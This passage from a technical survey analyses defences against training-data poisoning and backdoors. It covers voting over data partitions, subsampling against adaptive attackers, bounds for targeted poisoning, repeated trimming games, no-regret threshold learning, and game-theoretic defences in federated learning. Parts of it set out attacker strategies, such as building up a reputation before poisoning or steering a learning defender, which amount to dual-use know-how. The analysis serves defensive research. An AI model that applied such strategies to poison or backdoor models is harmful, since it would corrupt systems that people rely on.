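A defender who uses a fixed partition of the training set doesn't need to keep it secret. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses a defender who splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Replacing an example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 10,000 examples are split evenly among 100 models, which vote 75 to 25. The attacker has to change 25 votes to create a tie, so the prediction will survive any 24 replacements.

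With random subsamples of 100 draws and the same three-to-one vote, the guarantee covers 28 replacements, only slightly more than the partition's 24, and estimating the vote shares accurately can take thousands of models instead of 100. The partition's guarantee of 24 requires assigning examples to parts by position. Some defenders instead assign them by hashing their content. Rose and Oprea note that a replacement can then affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins, which would cut the guarantee to 12.

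### Does it matter if the attacker sees the data first?

Subsampling also bears on the broader distinction between adaptive and oblivious attackers. An adaptive attacker sees the genuine sample before deciding what to corrupt, while an oblivious attacker knows the data's distribution but must choose a plan before the sample is drawn. Researchers have proved some guarantees only against oblivious attackers.

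Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that subsampling can extend such guarantees to adaptive attackers. Take any algorithm that needs k examples. The defender collects a larger pool of n examples, which the adaptive attacker corrupts, and then draws k of them at random without replacement and runs the algorithm once. Now take any yes-or-no test of the result, such as whether the model's error exceeds 10%. The highest chance of a "yes" that the adaptive attacker can achieve is within ε of what an oblivious attacker could achieve against the original algorithm, provided that n is of the order of

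k⁴ (ln c)² / ε⁴

Both attackers have the same budget, for example 1% of the sample for one and 1% of the distribution for the other. The number c counts the possible outcomes for a single example. It is 2 if the attacker can only delete examples, because each one is either kept or deleted, and far larger if the attacker can change an example to anything.

For k = 100, c = 2 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 480 billion examples, before an unstated constant. The true requirement may be much lower, but some increase is unavoidable. Suppose the defender wants to estimate M, the number of different values a uniform distribution can take, and the attacker can delete part of the sample. A sample of roughly √M examples already contains a few repeated values, and the number of repeats indicates the size of M. An adaptive attacker can delete these repeats, which an oblivious attacker can't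 do because it doesn't know which values will repeat. Blanc and Valiant prove that the defender then needs roughly M examples against the adaptive attacker, instead of √M.

Their proof relies on mixed strategies because a single oblivious attack can't always match the effect of an adaptive one, even when the data are tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the adaptive attacker can change half of the tosses in the pool. The attacker changes whichever side is rarer, which makes the pool all heads or all tails with equal probability. Two tosses from that pool always agree, and are as likely to be heads as tails. An oblivious attack can only change the coin's bias, and no bias produces this pattern. The attacker can produce it by choosing at random between two oblivious attacks, one that makes the coin always land heads and one that makes it always land tails.

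Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is within ε of some mix of oblivious attacks. At least one oblivious attack in the mix does no worse than the mix's average, so it does at most ε worse than the adaptive attack. To construct the mix, they fix the values of a small random group of examples in the corrupted pool. The pinning lemma implies that small groups of the remaining examples then behave almost independently, as they would under an oblivious attack. Each way of fixing the values gives one attack in the mix. The pool has to be much larger than the fixed group, or these attacks could exceed the oblivious attacker's budget.

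The question goes back to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), which showed that if any algorithm can make the two attackers equivalent, subsampling can.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a data set adds little protection. Hiding the subsample protects more, because with a pool of 10,000 examples and a budget of 1%, an attacker who knew which 100 the defender would draw could replace all of them.

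### Problems where secret data help

The equivalence assumes that the defender can collect more data. When the amount of data is fixed, an adaptive attacker can be much more dangerous. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study the task of deciding whether bell-shaped data in p dimensions have their centre at zero or at least a distance α away. If the attacker corrupts a share η of the sample, the number of examples needed, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is

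- against an adaptive attacker: max( √p/α², pη²/α⁴ )
- against an oblivious attacker: max( √p/α², pη³/α⁴, min( p^(2/3) η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), pη/α² ) )

With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and η = 1%, these formulas give 1,000,000 and about 215,000. As the number of dimensions grows, their ratio approaches 1/η, which is 100 here. The gap remains even if the adaptive attacker can only add examples.

Canonne and colleagues therefore suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, but their results limit its usefulness. The method that exploits the oblivious attacker's ignorance includes a filtering step that is too slow for large problems, and they give strong evidence that the gap between the two attackers disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. For the closely related task of estimating the centre, the defender needs about the same amount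 of data against either attacker, even with unlimited computing.

### Why deterministic learners fail against targeted attacks

Randomness matters more when the attacker wants one particular prediction to be wrong. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the training set and the target example before changing a share η of the training set. In their simplest case, the learner sees many tosses of a coin and has to guess the result of one more, which the attacker already knows.

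If the training set is 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and η = 1%, the attacker can change 100 tosses. Without an attack, any guess is wrong half the time. If the learner guesses whichever side is more common in the training set, the attacker can nearly always choose that side, because the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. The guess is then wrong about 98% of the time.

Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. As the coin's bias moves from always tails to always heads, any rule that learns from the data has to switch its guess somewhere, and near that point changing a few tosses changes the guess. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to have an error rate at least about twice the lowest possible.

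A learner who takes the majority of 101 randomly drawn tosses does much better. The attacker can lower the share of heads in the pool from 50% to 49%, which makes tails the majority of the 101 about 58% of the time. The excess error, meaning the error above the lowest possible, falls from 48 points to 8. A smaller subsample would weaken the attacker further, but it would often misjudge a coin that really is biased.

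### The best possible error

No learner can do much better than this. Again with η = 1%, a competent learner must go from almost never guessing heads to almost always guessing heads as the coin's true chance of heads rises from 40% to 60%. The attacker can make that chance look 1 point higher or lower, a span of 2 points in a 20-point range. Somewhere in the range, a 2-point shift must change the learner's probability of guessing heads by about 10 points, or √η.

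For more general models, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(Vη), apart from logarithmic factors. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in every way but not four, so their VC dimension is 3.

Hanneke and colleagues had shown that if some model in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest achievable error is of the order of Vη. A deterministic vote over a fixed partition achieves it. For V = 3 and one changed example in 10,000, Vη is 0.03%, while √(Vη), which applies when no model is perfect, is 1.7%. Targeted poisoning is therefore a much greater threat in the second case, which is the usual one. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker controls the same share of it.

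These formulas describe how the error grows, but a defender could not use them as guarantees. With its constants included, the upper bound is 36 √(Vη) ln(e/(Vη)), which falls below 100% only when Vη is under about 4 in a million. For straight lines, that means about one changed example in 700,000. The lower bound is √(Vη)/36, or about 0.05% in the example with one change in 10,000, so a wide gap remains between the error an attacker can certainly cause and the error the learner can certainly prevent.

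Plain subsampling achieves the best rate for the coin, but it may not for other problems, because many learning algorithms can produce a completely different model after a few changes to a small sample. Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose a model at random, with probability proportional to

e^(−t × training error)

Here t controls how strongly the choice favours accurate models. (When the class is infinite, they first use a small random subsample to reduce it to a finite list.) Changing a share η of the data changes each model's training error by at most η, so it multiplies the model's chance of selection by at most e^(2tη). In the coin example, their formula sets t to about 8.3, so no model's chance of selection can grow by more than 18%. The attacker then wins about 54% of the time.

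### If the attacker sees the random bits

Subsampling doesn't protect the coin-guesser if the attacker sees the draw first, because someone who can change 100 tosses can decide the majority of any 101. But Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a learner can randomize so that the attacker gains nothing from seeing the random choices.

The defender first computes the probability P that the random learner would guess heads from the training set, averaged over all possible draws. The defender then draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and guesses heads if r is no greater than P. In the subsampling example, the attack lowers P from 0.50 to 0.42, so it changes the guess only when r falls between those two values. If r is 0.2, the guess is heads with or without the attack, and if r is 0.9, it is tails either way. An attacker who sees r knows whether the attack will work, but cannot make it work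 more often.

This requires r to be independent of the coin and the target toss. If the attacker could choose the coin's bias after seeing r, the learner would in effect be deterministic, and the attacker could pick the bias at which the guess switches.

### Certified guarantees in 2026

Rose and Oprea extend voting guarantees to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker may alter both the training images and the image to be classified. Their defender combines subsampling with random noise, which masks small alterations. The guarantee depends on how many training images the attacker changes and by how much.

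They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the models are guaranteed to classify correctly under any permitted attack. On MNIST-1-7, they allowed the attacker to change 2% of the training images and every test image, each by a distance of at most 1. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one black pixel white, or changing 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range. Certified accuracy stayed above 45%. With RAB, an earlier defence that adds noise but trains on all the data, it was negligible once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

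The models in this test trained on only 100 images each. At that size, subsampling alone cannot certify anything above about 0.7% poison, because more than half of the subsamples would then contain a poisoned image. Certifying 2% is possible only because the attacker can't alter each image very much. In tests on all ten MNIST digits without a trigger, raising the distance the attacker could move each image from 1 to 2 removed almost all of the advantage over subsampling alone.

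A real attack may cause less than the 55% error that a certified accuracy of 45% allows. The attacks that Suya and colleagues tested did far less harm to linear classifiers on the same images, although those attacks did not target individual images or use triggers. Much of the difference probably comes from the worst-case assumptions behind the certificate.

The method requires a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble, on data sets of at most 60,000 images. They list this as a limitation and say they do not yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise. The method in its present form is impractical for models that take a lot of computation to train even once.

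### Compared with a random threshold

| Defence | What must stay hidden | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random threshold | The draw, until the poison is in place | A limit on the average loss, if the damage estimates are right | Some genuine data |
| Vote over random subsamples | The draws, until the poison is in place | Certain predictions cannot change, up to a stated amount of poison | Often thousands of models, each with little data |
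| Vote over a fixed partition | Nothing | The same, without any chance of a sampling error | One model for each part, each with little data |
| One random subsample | The draw, until the poison is in place | Almost the same result against adaptive as against oblivious attackers | A much larger pool |
| Random choice of model, using r | Nothing | Excess error of the order of √(Vη) | Working out P for each prediction |

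A random threshold depends heavily on the attacker not knowing which threshold was drawn. In the two-by-two game, a defender whose draw leaks does worse than one who uses the best fixed filter. A vote over a fixed partition doesn't depend on secrecy, and it also protects against kinds of poison the defender never thought to test.

However, voting guarantees cover only small amounts of poison. With 20% poison, as in Ou and Samavi's experiments, the defender could draw only three examples per subsample and still keep half of the subsamples clean, which is too few to train a useful model. The random threshold still gave fairly accurate models in those experiments, though without any guarantee against a better-designed attack. Voting therefore protects better when poison is rare and training a model takes little compute, but a defender who faces a lot of poison still needs a filter.

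Voting can also be combined with filtering, because the voting guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, including one that filters its own subsample before training, with a fixed or random threshold. But the filter has to run separately inside each subsample. If it runs on the whole pool first, poison can shift the class centres and change which genuine examples survive. A single poison example could then affect every model, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

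## What changes when poisoning and filtering are repeated?

If a model is retrained every week, the attacker and the defender play a new round each week. The attacker can study what the filter removed last time, and the defender can study the poison it caught. Each side can also base its next move on the other's last one. For example, the defender might filter lightly while there is little poison and threaten to filter harshly if there is more, a threat that would be pointless in a single-round game.

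A threat can only help if both sides want to avoid the same outcome. A strictly zero-sum game has no such outcome, because whatever hurts the attacker helps the defender. In a repeated game, this week's poison can influence next week's threshold, so it matters again who gains when the filter discards genuine data. If the attacker gains nothing, harsh filtering is bad for both sides, and both may prefer weak poison and a light filter. If the attacker does gain, as Ou assumes, harsh filtering is not much of a threat.

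### The trimming game

In Fu and colleagues' model, a data collector receives a new batch in each round and trims it by removing the examples farthest from the centre. The attacker may control many accounts and knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker gains nothing from discarded data.

Each player can play soft or hard. A soft attack places poison fairly close to the centre and does damage Pₛ, while a hard attack places it far out and does damage Pₕ. Soft trimming removes only the outer edge, and the clean data it discards causes a loss of Tₛ. Hard trimming cuts much closer to the centre and stops both attacks, but it discards more clean data, causing a loss of Tₕ. The model assumes that Pₕ > Tₕ ≫ Pₛ > Tₛ. The table shows the payoffs for the invented values Pₛ = 2, Pₕ = 10, Tₛ = 1 and Tₕ = 6.

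| | Soft attack | Hard attack |
|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | Collector loses 3, attacker gains 2 | Collector loses 11, attacker gains 10 |
| Hard trimming | Collector loses 6, attacker gains 0 | Collector loses 6, attacker gains 0 |

In a single round, the only stable pair of fixed strategies is hard trimming against a hard attack. Both players would do better with soft trimming and a soft attack, but the attacker would then switch to a hard attack. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is slightly loose, because a prisoner does best by defecting whatever the other prisoner does, whereas the collector prefers soft trimming when the attack is soft.

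The signs in one cell of the published table differ from those used here. For soft trimming against a hard attack, the table gives the collector Pₕ − Tₛ and the attacker −Pₕ, so the collector would gain from the attack and the attacker would lose. Both players would then choose soft in a single round, and there would be no dilemma. The signs used here follow from the paper's definitions and lead to the equilibrium it describes, so the printed ones are almost certainly an error.

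### When does the threat work?

Suppose the collector trims softly until it detects a hard attack, then trims hard forever. Fu and colleagues call this rule tit-for-tat, but game theorists usually call it "grim trigger" and use "tit-for-tat" for copying the opponent's last move, which allows forgiveness. The threat is credible because hard trimming is the collector's best response to a hard attack.

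Whether the attacker holds back depends on four quantities:

- g is what the attacker gains per round from a hard attack
- δ is what the attacker gives up per round by holding back, so a restrained attack earns g − δ
- d is the discount factor, meaning how much a gain in the next round is worth compared with the same gain now
- p is the probability that the collector fails to notice a hard attack

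An attacker who always holds back earns (g − δ) + d(g − δ) + d²(g − δ) and so on, which adds up to (g − δ)/(1 − d). An attacker who attacks hard earns g now and can repeat the attack only if the collector misses it, so the total is g/(1 − dp). Holding back is better if

δ < g(d − dp)/(1 − dp)

For d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the factor is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The attacker will give up as much as 82% of the gain from a hard attack, even though the collector misses half of all hard attacks. In the table above, a soft attack earns 2 instead of 10, which is 80% less, so the threat is barely enough to deter hard attacks. It would fail if the collector missed more than about 56% of them.

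Fu and colleagues set g to an average of the two players' gains from cooperation because they consider the game symmetric. The payoff table isn't symmetric, since only the collector's payoff includes a penalty for trimming, so it seems safer to use the attacker's own payoffs, as in this example.

The condition also assumes that the collector never mistakes a soft attack for a hard one. If it did so in 5% of rounds, cooperation would last 20 rounds on average, and the attacker would expect to gain less by holding back. A soft attack would then have to earn at least 26% as much as a hard one, instead of 18%. The attacker in the example would no longer hold back.

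The number of rounds must also be uncertain or unlimited. If both players know which round is the last, the attacker has no reason to hold back in it, so the collector will trim hard in that round whatever the attacker did earlier. The threat of hard trimming therefore can't deter the attacker in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If there are several independent attackers, one who ignores the threat can end the cooperation for everyone, because hard trimming punishes them all.

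### A more forgiving rule

With any chance of a false alarm, permanent punishment will eventually begin even if the attacker always holds back. Fu and colleagues therefore propose an "elastic" rule, which adjusts the threshold in proportion to the poison:

threshold = (1 − kq) × soft threshold + kq × hard threshold

Here q is the measured severity of the poison, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k sets the strength of the response. With k = 0.5, the worst possible poison moves the threshold halfway from soft to hard. When the poison becomes milder, the threshold moves back.

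To analyse this rule, they borrow the principle of least action from physics, which determines a moving object's path from a single quantity calculated over the whole path. They assume the players' cumulative payoffs obey the same principle, with rounds in place of time. Under this assumption, the elastic rule acts like a spring between two weights, and the payoffs swing back and forth.

This assumption is an axiom in the paper, and nothing about the players' incentives supports it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker must have no better response to the collector's rule, but the spring equations do not test for one. The conclusion also conflicts with the payoff table, in which the collector loses something in every round and the attacker never loses anything, so their cumulative payoffs can't swing back and forth. The printed equation also has a sign error, which would make the gap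 between the two payoffs grow exponentially. The proof of the tit-for-tat condition does account for the attacker's incentives, because it compares the attacker's two options directly.

### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar examples, on three data sets with 600 to 20,000 examples. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and Fu and colleagues averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They compared their rules with two versions of a fixed threshold and with no filter.

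When at most 1% of the data was poison, not filtering gave the best results, because every filter removed genuine data to prevent very little damage. (Some captions give this range as 0 to 10%, but that would overlap with the next range, 5 to 15%.) When poison made up 20 to 50%, the new rules clearly beat the fixed thresholds, and the elastic rule with k = 0.5 usually did best. A defender who expects almost no poison may therefore do better without a filter, at least as long as so little poison can't do much harm. That was true of these clusters, but not of the spam classifiers that Koh and colleagues damaged with 3% poison.

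A support vector machine trained on the smallest data set, with 40% poison, gave less impressive results:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8% |
| No filter | 95.5% |
| Fixed threshold, two versions | 95.1% and 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, k = 0.1 and k = 0.5 | 95.6% and 95.7% |

Since this data set has only 600 examples, the elastic rule's advantage over no filter comes to about one example.

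A bigger problem is that the simulated attacker follows a set formula instead of looking for the most harmful attack. In the elastic tests, each side adjusts its position in response to the other's last position. With a reference threshold at the 90th percentile and k = 0.5, the collector settles on trimming at about the 87.3rd percentile and the attacker on placing poison at about the 85.7th. An attacker who wanted to do more damage could move the poison outwards, almost to the 87.3rd. With k = 0.1, the gap widens to 2.6 points. In the stronger of the two fixed-threshold tests, the attacker stays only 1 point inside the boundary. The elastic rule was therefore tested against a less aggressive attacker than the fixed threshold was, which may account for some of its advantage. The tit-for-tat tests with k-means assumed that cooperation never broke down.

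Fu and colleagues tested attackers who depart from the equilibrium and concluded that these attackers gain less, but their figures do not establish this. Under the elastic rule, poison made up 14.4% of the remaining data when the attacker followed the supposed equilibrium and 22.7% when the attacker departed from it completely. The surviving poison may have done less damage per example when the attacker departed, but the table does not measure damage. The table also labels poison at the 99th percentile as equilibrium play and poison at the 90th as greedy, although the model defines poison near the outer edge as the hard attack.

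### Learning the threshold from experience

A defender can also use past rounds without making threats. No-regret learning is a family of methods that shift probability towards the choices that would have worked best so far. In one standard version, the defender starts with K thresholds of equal weight and draws one in each round with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the defender works out the loss L that each threshold would have caused, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies that threshold's weight by

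e^(−sL), with s = √(8 ln K / T)

where T is the number of rounds. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's expected average loss will exceed that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight by at most

√(ln K / 2T)

For 10 thresholds and 1,000 rounds, this bound on the average regret is about 0.034, or 3.4% of the range between the smallest and largest possible loss. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method and all past draws, as long as the current draw stays hidden.

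In a zero-sum game, the defender's average loss also approaches the value of the game, without the defender solving the game first. In the two-by-two game with a value of 5.8, losses range from 3 to 10. After 1,000 rounds, the expected average loss would be at most about 5.93.

However, a model that retrains weekly would need 19 years to complete 1,000 rounds. After one year, the bound for 10 thresholds is still about 0.15. No-regret learning is therefore better suited to systems that update daily or hourly.

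The best fixed threshold in hindsight is also a limited standard, because it takes the poison that arrived as given and ignores how the attacker would have behaved under a different rule. In the trimming game, a no-regret learner can expect to lose about 6 per round against a determined attacker, while a defender whose threat works loses only 3.

### When the defender cannot see the damage

The method above requires the defender to know how much loss every threshold would have caused, which means retraining the model once per threshold and testing each version on trusted data. A defender who measures only the loss from the threshold used can switch to another standard method, but its bound is looser, at √(2K ln K / T), or about 0.21 for 10 thresholds and 1,000 rounds. Often the defender can't measure even that loss, because a targeted attack may leave the overall error unchanged, and the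 defender would have to know which inputs to test.

*Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) shows that a defender can sometimes learn a good threshold without observing the damage an adversary does. A data collector receives two reports of an unknown number, one honest and one from an adversary, and accepts them if the gap between them is within a threshold. The collector never learns the true number, but it can count how often each threshold leads to acceptance. It then uses a known curve to convert that frequency into the error the adversary must be causing.

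This conversion is possible because the adversary gains only from accepted reports, so it has to balance the error it introduces against the chance of acceptance. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* uses the same incentive, which makes the adversary hold back even in a single round, without threats about later rounds.

In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the collector's payoff averaged 0.09 per round less than that of the best fixed threshold, where the best possible payoff was 44.8. An older method, which explored for the first 45,920 rounds and then kept one threshold, fell short by 0.14. For a single threshold, the proven worst-case average shortfall shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

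Applying this to poisoning would be difficult because the collector must know the curve that links acceptance to error. For a trained model, that curve depends on the data, the learning algorithm and the kind of poison. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also assume a short-sighted adversary, who responds to the current threshold without considering what the collector will learn from the response.

### Deceiving a defender who learns

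An attacker who thinks ahead can exploit the way a defender learns. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies this in security games, where a defender divides guards among targets and learns the attacker's preferences by watching which ones the attacker chooses.

In the example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B. A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time, which makes the attacker indifferent between the targets. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.75, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25. But if the attacker behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard each half the time. The attacker can then attack A for an expected gain of 1.5, which doubles the defender's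 expected loss to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that in these games, an attacker can always do best by steering the defender towards the maximin strategy, which minimises the defender's worst-case loss. The defender can compute this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker's payoffs, and so gains nothing from learning.

Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy for responding to whatever the attacker's behaviour suggests. In the example, a defender who seems to face an attacker with equal preferences could guard B 49% of the time instead of 50%. To keep up the pretence, the attacker would have to attack B and would gain 0.51, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. This relies on Gan and colleagues' assumption that the attacker keeps up the pretence after the defender has finished learning.

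The trick is harmless in a zero-sum poisoning game, because the defender's best mix is already the maximin strategy. But a defender who estimates damage from past attacks can be fooled in a similar way. In the two-by-two game, if the attacker holds back until far poison seems to do 5 points of damage instead of 10, the defender will use the loose filter with probability 4/5 instead of 2/5. A full-strength attack then causes an expected loss of 8.6 instead of 5.8. A defender who measures damage by attacking a copy of the model avoids this problem, because the estimates do not depend on the attacker's behaviour.

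Learning methods also have to allow for multiple attackers and a changing number of attacks. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) notes that earlier methods with regret guarantees assumed one attacker making one attack per round. Poisoners can break this assumption by adding many examples one week and none the next.

### Federated learning as a repeated game

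In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, some of the devices train it further on their own data, and the server combines their updates. The defender therefore has to filter updates instead of examples, usually over hundreds of rounds. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds fail here because attackers learn to imitate honest devices. It proposes a defence that keeps a trust score for each device and learns from round to round how to use the scores.

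*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) had already described the contest as a Stackelberg Markov game, in which a state, here the current model, changes from round to round. The server commits first to a policy for combining updates in any state, and the attacker responds with a policy of their own.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach further. The server first learns a policy in simulation, against attackers that use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to plan over many rounds. Once real training begins, the server adjusts that policy to the attack it encounters. Simulating the devices requires a small amount of trusted data (100 to 200 images in the experiments), which a generative model expands.

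The next table shows how often a backdoor worked after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The attacks followed fixed plans, and the learned defence had been trained against these types of attack.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Best of four other defences | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| Backdoor with its trigger split among devices | 78% | 63% | 28% |
| Ordinary backdoor plus an indiscriminate attack | 82% | 3% | 0.3% |
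| Split backdoor plus an indiscriminate attack | 18% | 63% | 21% |

Without any attack, the figure is about 10%, as expected by chance with ten classes, so the existing defences had already neutralised the ordinary backdoor. The learned defence made a real difference against the split one. (The 18% in the last row is no success for plain averaging, because the model's accuracy had fallen to 11%.)

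Attackers who adapt are harder to stop. When the attacker used reinforcement learning and the server did not know the trigger, the backdoor still worked almost half the time at the end of training. Reconstructing the likely trigger during training reduced that rate considerably. Li and colleagues prove that their learning method converges, but only to a point where neither side can gain much from a small change of policy, so a large change might still help the attacker.

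In a more recent model, the server remembers how each device has behaved. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, give each device a reputation R, which falls when its updates look suspicious. The server chooses a sensitivity λ, and the attacker chooses the share ρ of a device's data to poison. The device's influence on the model is roughly proportional to R + θ − λρ, where θ is a constant, so the attack's effect is proportional to

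ρ(R + θ − λρ)

The effect is largest at ρ = (R + θ)/(2λ). With θ = 0.6 and λ = 1, an attacker with a reputation of 0.8 does best by poisoning 70% of the data, for an effect of 0.49. If the reputation falls to 0.4, the best share is 50% and the effect is 0.25.

Wehbi and colleagues tested this defence on two sets of traffic-sign images with 300 devices. Attackers made up to 30% of the devices taking part in each round. Backdoors worked about 1% to 11% of the time, compared with 23% to 76% under two other recent defences, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 95% to 98%.

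In the game behind these results, the server's objective omits the harm of penalising honest devices, so the best sensitivity is always the highest one allowed, and Wehbi and colleagues have to set that limit by judgement. Their attacker also maximises only the effect in the current round. An attacker who planned ahead could send honest updates until their reputation reached its maximum of 1, and then poison 80% of the data for an effect of 0.64.

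Another model relies on payments instead of reputation. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) makes poisoning unprofitable by adding a lightweight check on devices' contributions, and reports high accuracy on two simple image sets even when half the devices were malicious.

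## What if attacking is costly or the attacker's goal is unknown?

In the zero-sum threshold game, poisoning requires no resources and any damage to the defender counts as a gain for the attacker, so the attacker always attacks. In practice, both sides use resources, and neither benefits from what the other uses. An attacker who would gain less than the attack requires does better not to attack. Other attackers, such as a contractor who wants a rival's bid blocked, may not care about the model's overall error. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) notes that assuming directly opposed aims in such cases may lead to an overly pessimistic classifier.

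### A game in which the attacker can stay away

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues assigned expenses to both players in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, the October 2026 paper mentioned earlier. In their scenario, cars broadcast their position and speed in safety messages and jointly train a classifier to detect falsified messages. With no central server, each car combines its model with those of cars in range.

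The attacker controls some of the cars and alters genuine messages in their training data to resemble falsified ones. The altered messages keep their "genuine" labels, so this is called clean-label poisoning. The classifier then learns to accept falsified messages of the same kind. The defence scores each message labelled genuine for signs that it belongs with the falsified ones, such as the labels of its nearest neighbours. It relabels the most suspicious messages and removes some of the others, so it is partly a filter.

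The defender decides whether to run this defence, and the attacker decides whether to attack. Let H be the damage from an undefended attack, h the damage from a defended one, c_A the cost of attacking and c_D the cost of defending. The table shows the four outcomes, with numbers from an invented example where H = 10, h = 4, c_A = 6 and c_D = 3.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence on | Defender loses h + c_D = 7, attacker gains h − c_A = −2 | Defender loses c_D = 3, attacker gains 0 |
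| Defence off | Defender loses H = 10, attacker gains H − c_A = 4 | Defender loses 0, attacker gains 0 |

There are three possible equilibria in fixed strategies:

- attack and defence, if c_A ≤ h and c_D ≤ H − h
- attack without defence, if c_A ≤ H and c_D ≥ H − h
- neither attack nor defence, if c_A ≥ H

Defence without an attack is never an equilibrium, because the defender could save c_D by switching the defence off.

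None of these conditions holds in the example. Attacking is worthwhile only if the defence is off, and defending is worthwhile only if there is an attack, so both players use mixed strategies. The attacker attacks with probability c_D/(H − h) = 1/2, and the defender runs the defence with probability (H − c_A)/(H − h) = 2/3. On average, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses 5.

As in the threshold game, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. If the cost of attacking rises from 6 to 8, the attacker therefore still attacks half the time, while the defender runs the defence only a third of the time and still loses 5. A higher cost does not help this defender until it reaches 10, when the attacks stop.

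Under the conditions given by Sagduyu and colleagues, a more effective defence can make attacks less frequent, but it cannot create an equilibrium with no attacks, because that requires c_A ≥ H and the defence does not change H. If the defence in the example stopped all the damage (h = 0), the frequency of attacks would fall from 50% to 30%. Their conclusion that a more effective defence shifts the game towards no attack is therefore stronger than their conditions support.

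### How they measured the payoffs

Sagduyu and colleagues measured the damage but not the costs. They trained small neural networks on VeReMi, a public data set of messages between vehicles, and poisoned 10% of the genuine messages at each compromised car. They measured how often the classifier accepted falsified messages altered in the same way. Without the defence, this rate rose significantly with the number of compromised cars. With the defence, it stayed low. Accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed in either case, so they left this effect out of the game.

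They tried a range of values for the two costs, in the same units as the success rate, so a defence cost of 0.2 is as bad for the defender as a 20-point rise in the attack's success. It is still unknown whether a real fleet would be in the mixed region or one of the others. They kept the cost of attacking the same when they varied the number of compromised cars, although compromising 40 cars must cost more than compromising one. Because the filter's threshold is fixed, the game can show whether to run the filter but not how strict to make it.

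### Deterrence by public commitment

Suppose the defender in the example publicly commits to running the defence 67% of the time, slightly more than 2/3. The attacker's average payoff from attacking would be 0.67 × (−2) + 0.33 × 4 = −0.02, so the attacker does not attack. The defender's average loss is then about 2 instead of 5, all of it from running the defence.

The saving comes entirely from avoided damage. Without the commitment, the loss of 5 consists of 2 points for the defence and 3 points of damage. The committed defender still spends almost exactly 2 points on the defence but suffers no damage. With the commitment, a higher cost of attacking also helps the defender. If the cost rises from 6 to 8, running the defence slightly more than a third of the time is enough, and the loss falls to about 1.

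The commitment has to be binding. Once the attacker stays away, the defender is tempted to switch off the defence and save the last 2 points, and an attacker who expects this will attack after all. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that an announcement alone is therefore not enough.

When the defence runs exactly 2/3 of the time, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away, but the defender loses 8 on average if there is an attack and 2 if there isn't. Raising the probability of defence slightly makes the attacker prefer to stay away. The defender would gain nothing from this in a zero-sum game, because two options that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. In the earlier game with loose and tight filters, for example, the defender's best mix loses 5.8 against both far and near poison, whether or not the defender publishes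 it.

Conitzer also describes a fast way to find the best mix to commit to. For each attacker option, a linear program finds the defender's best mix among those that make that option the attacker's best response. The defender then picks the best of these mixes. In the example, the defender loses at least 8 with a mix that makes attacking worthwhile and about 2 with one that deters the attack. No comparably fast method is known for finding ordinary Nash equilibria in games that aren't zero-sum.

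A defender who can't prove that the draws are random could commit to always running the defence. The defender would then lose 3, which is still less than 5.

### Deterrence with a limited number of checks

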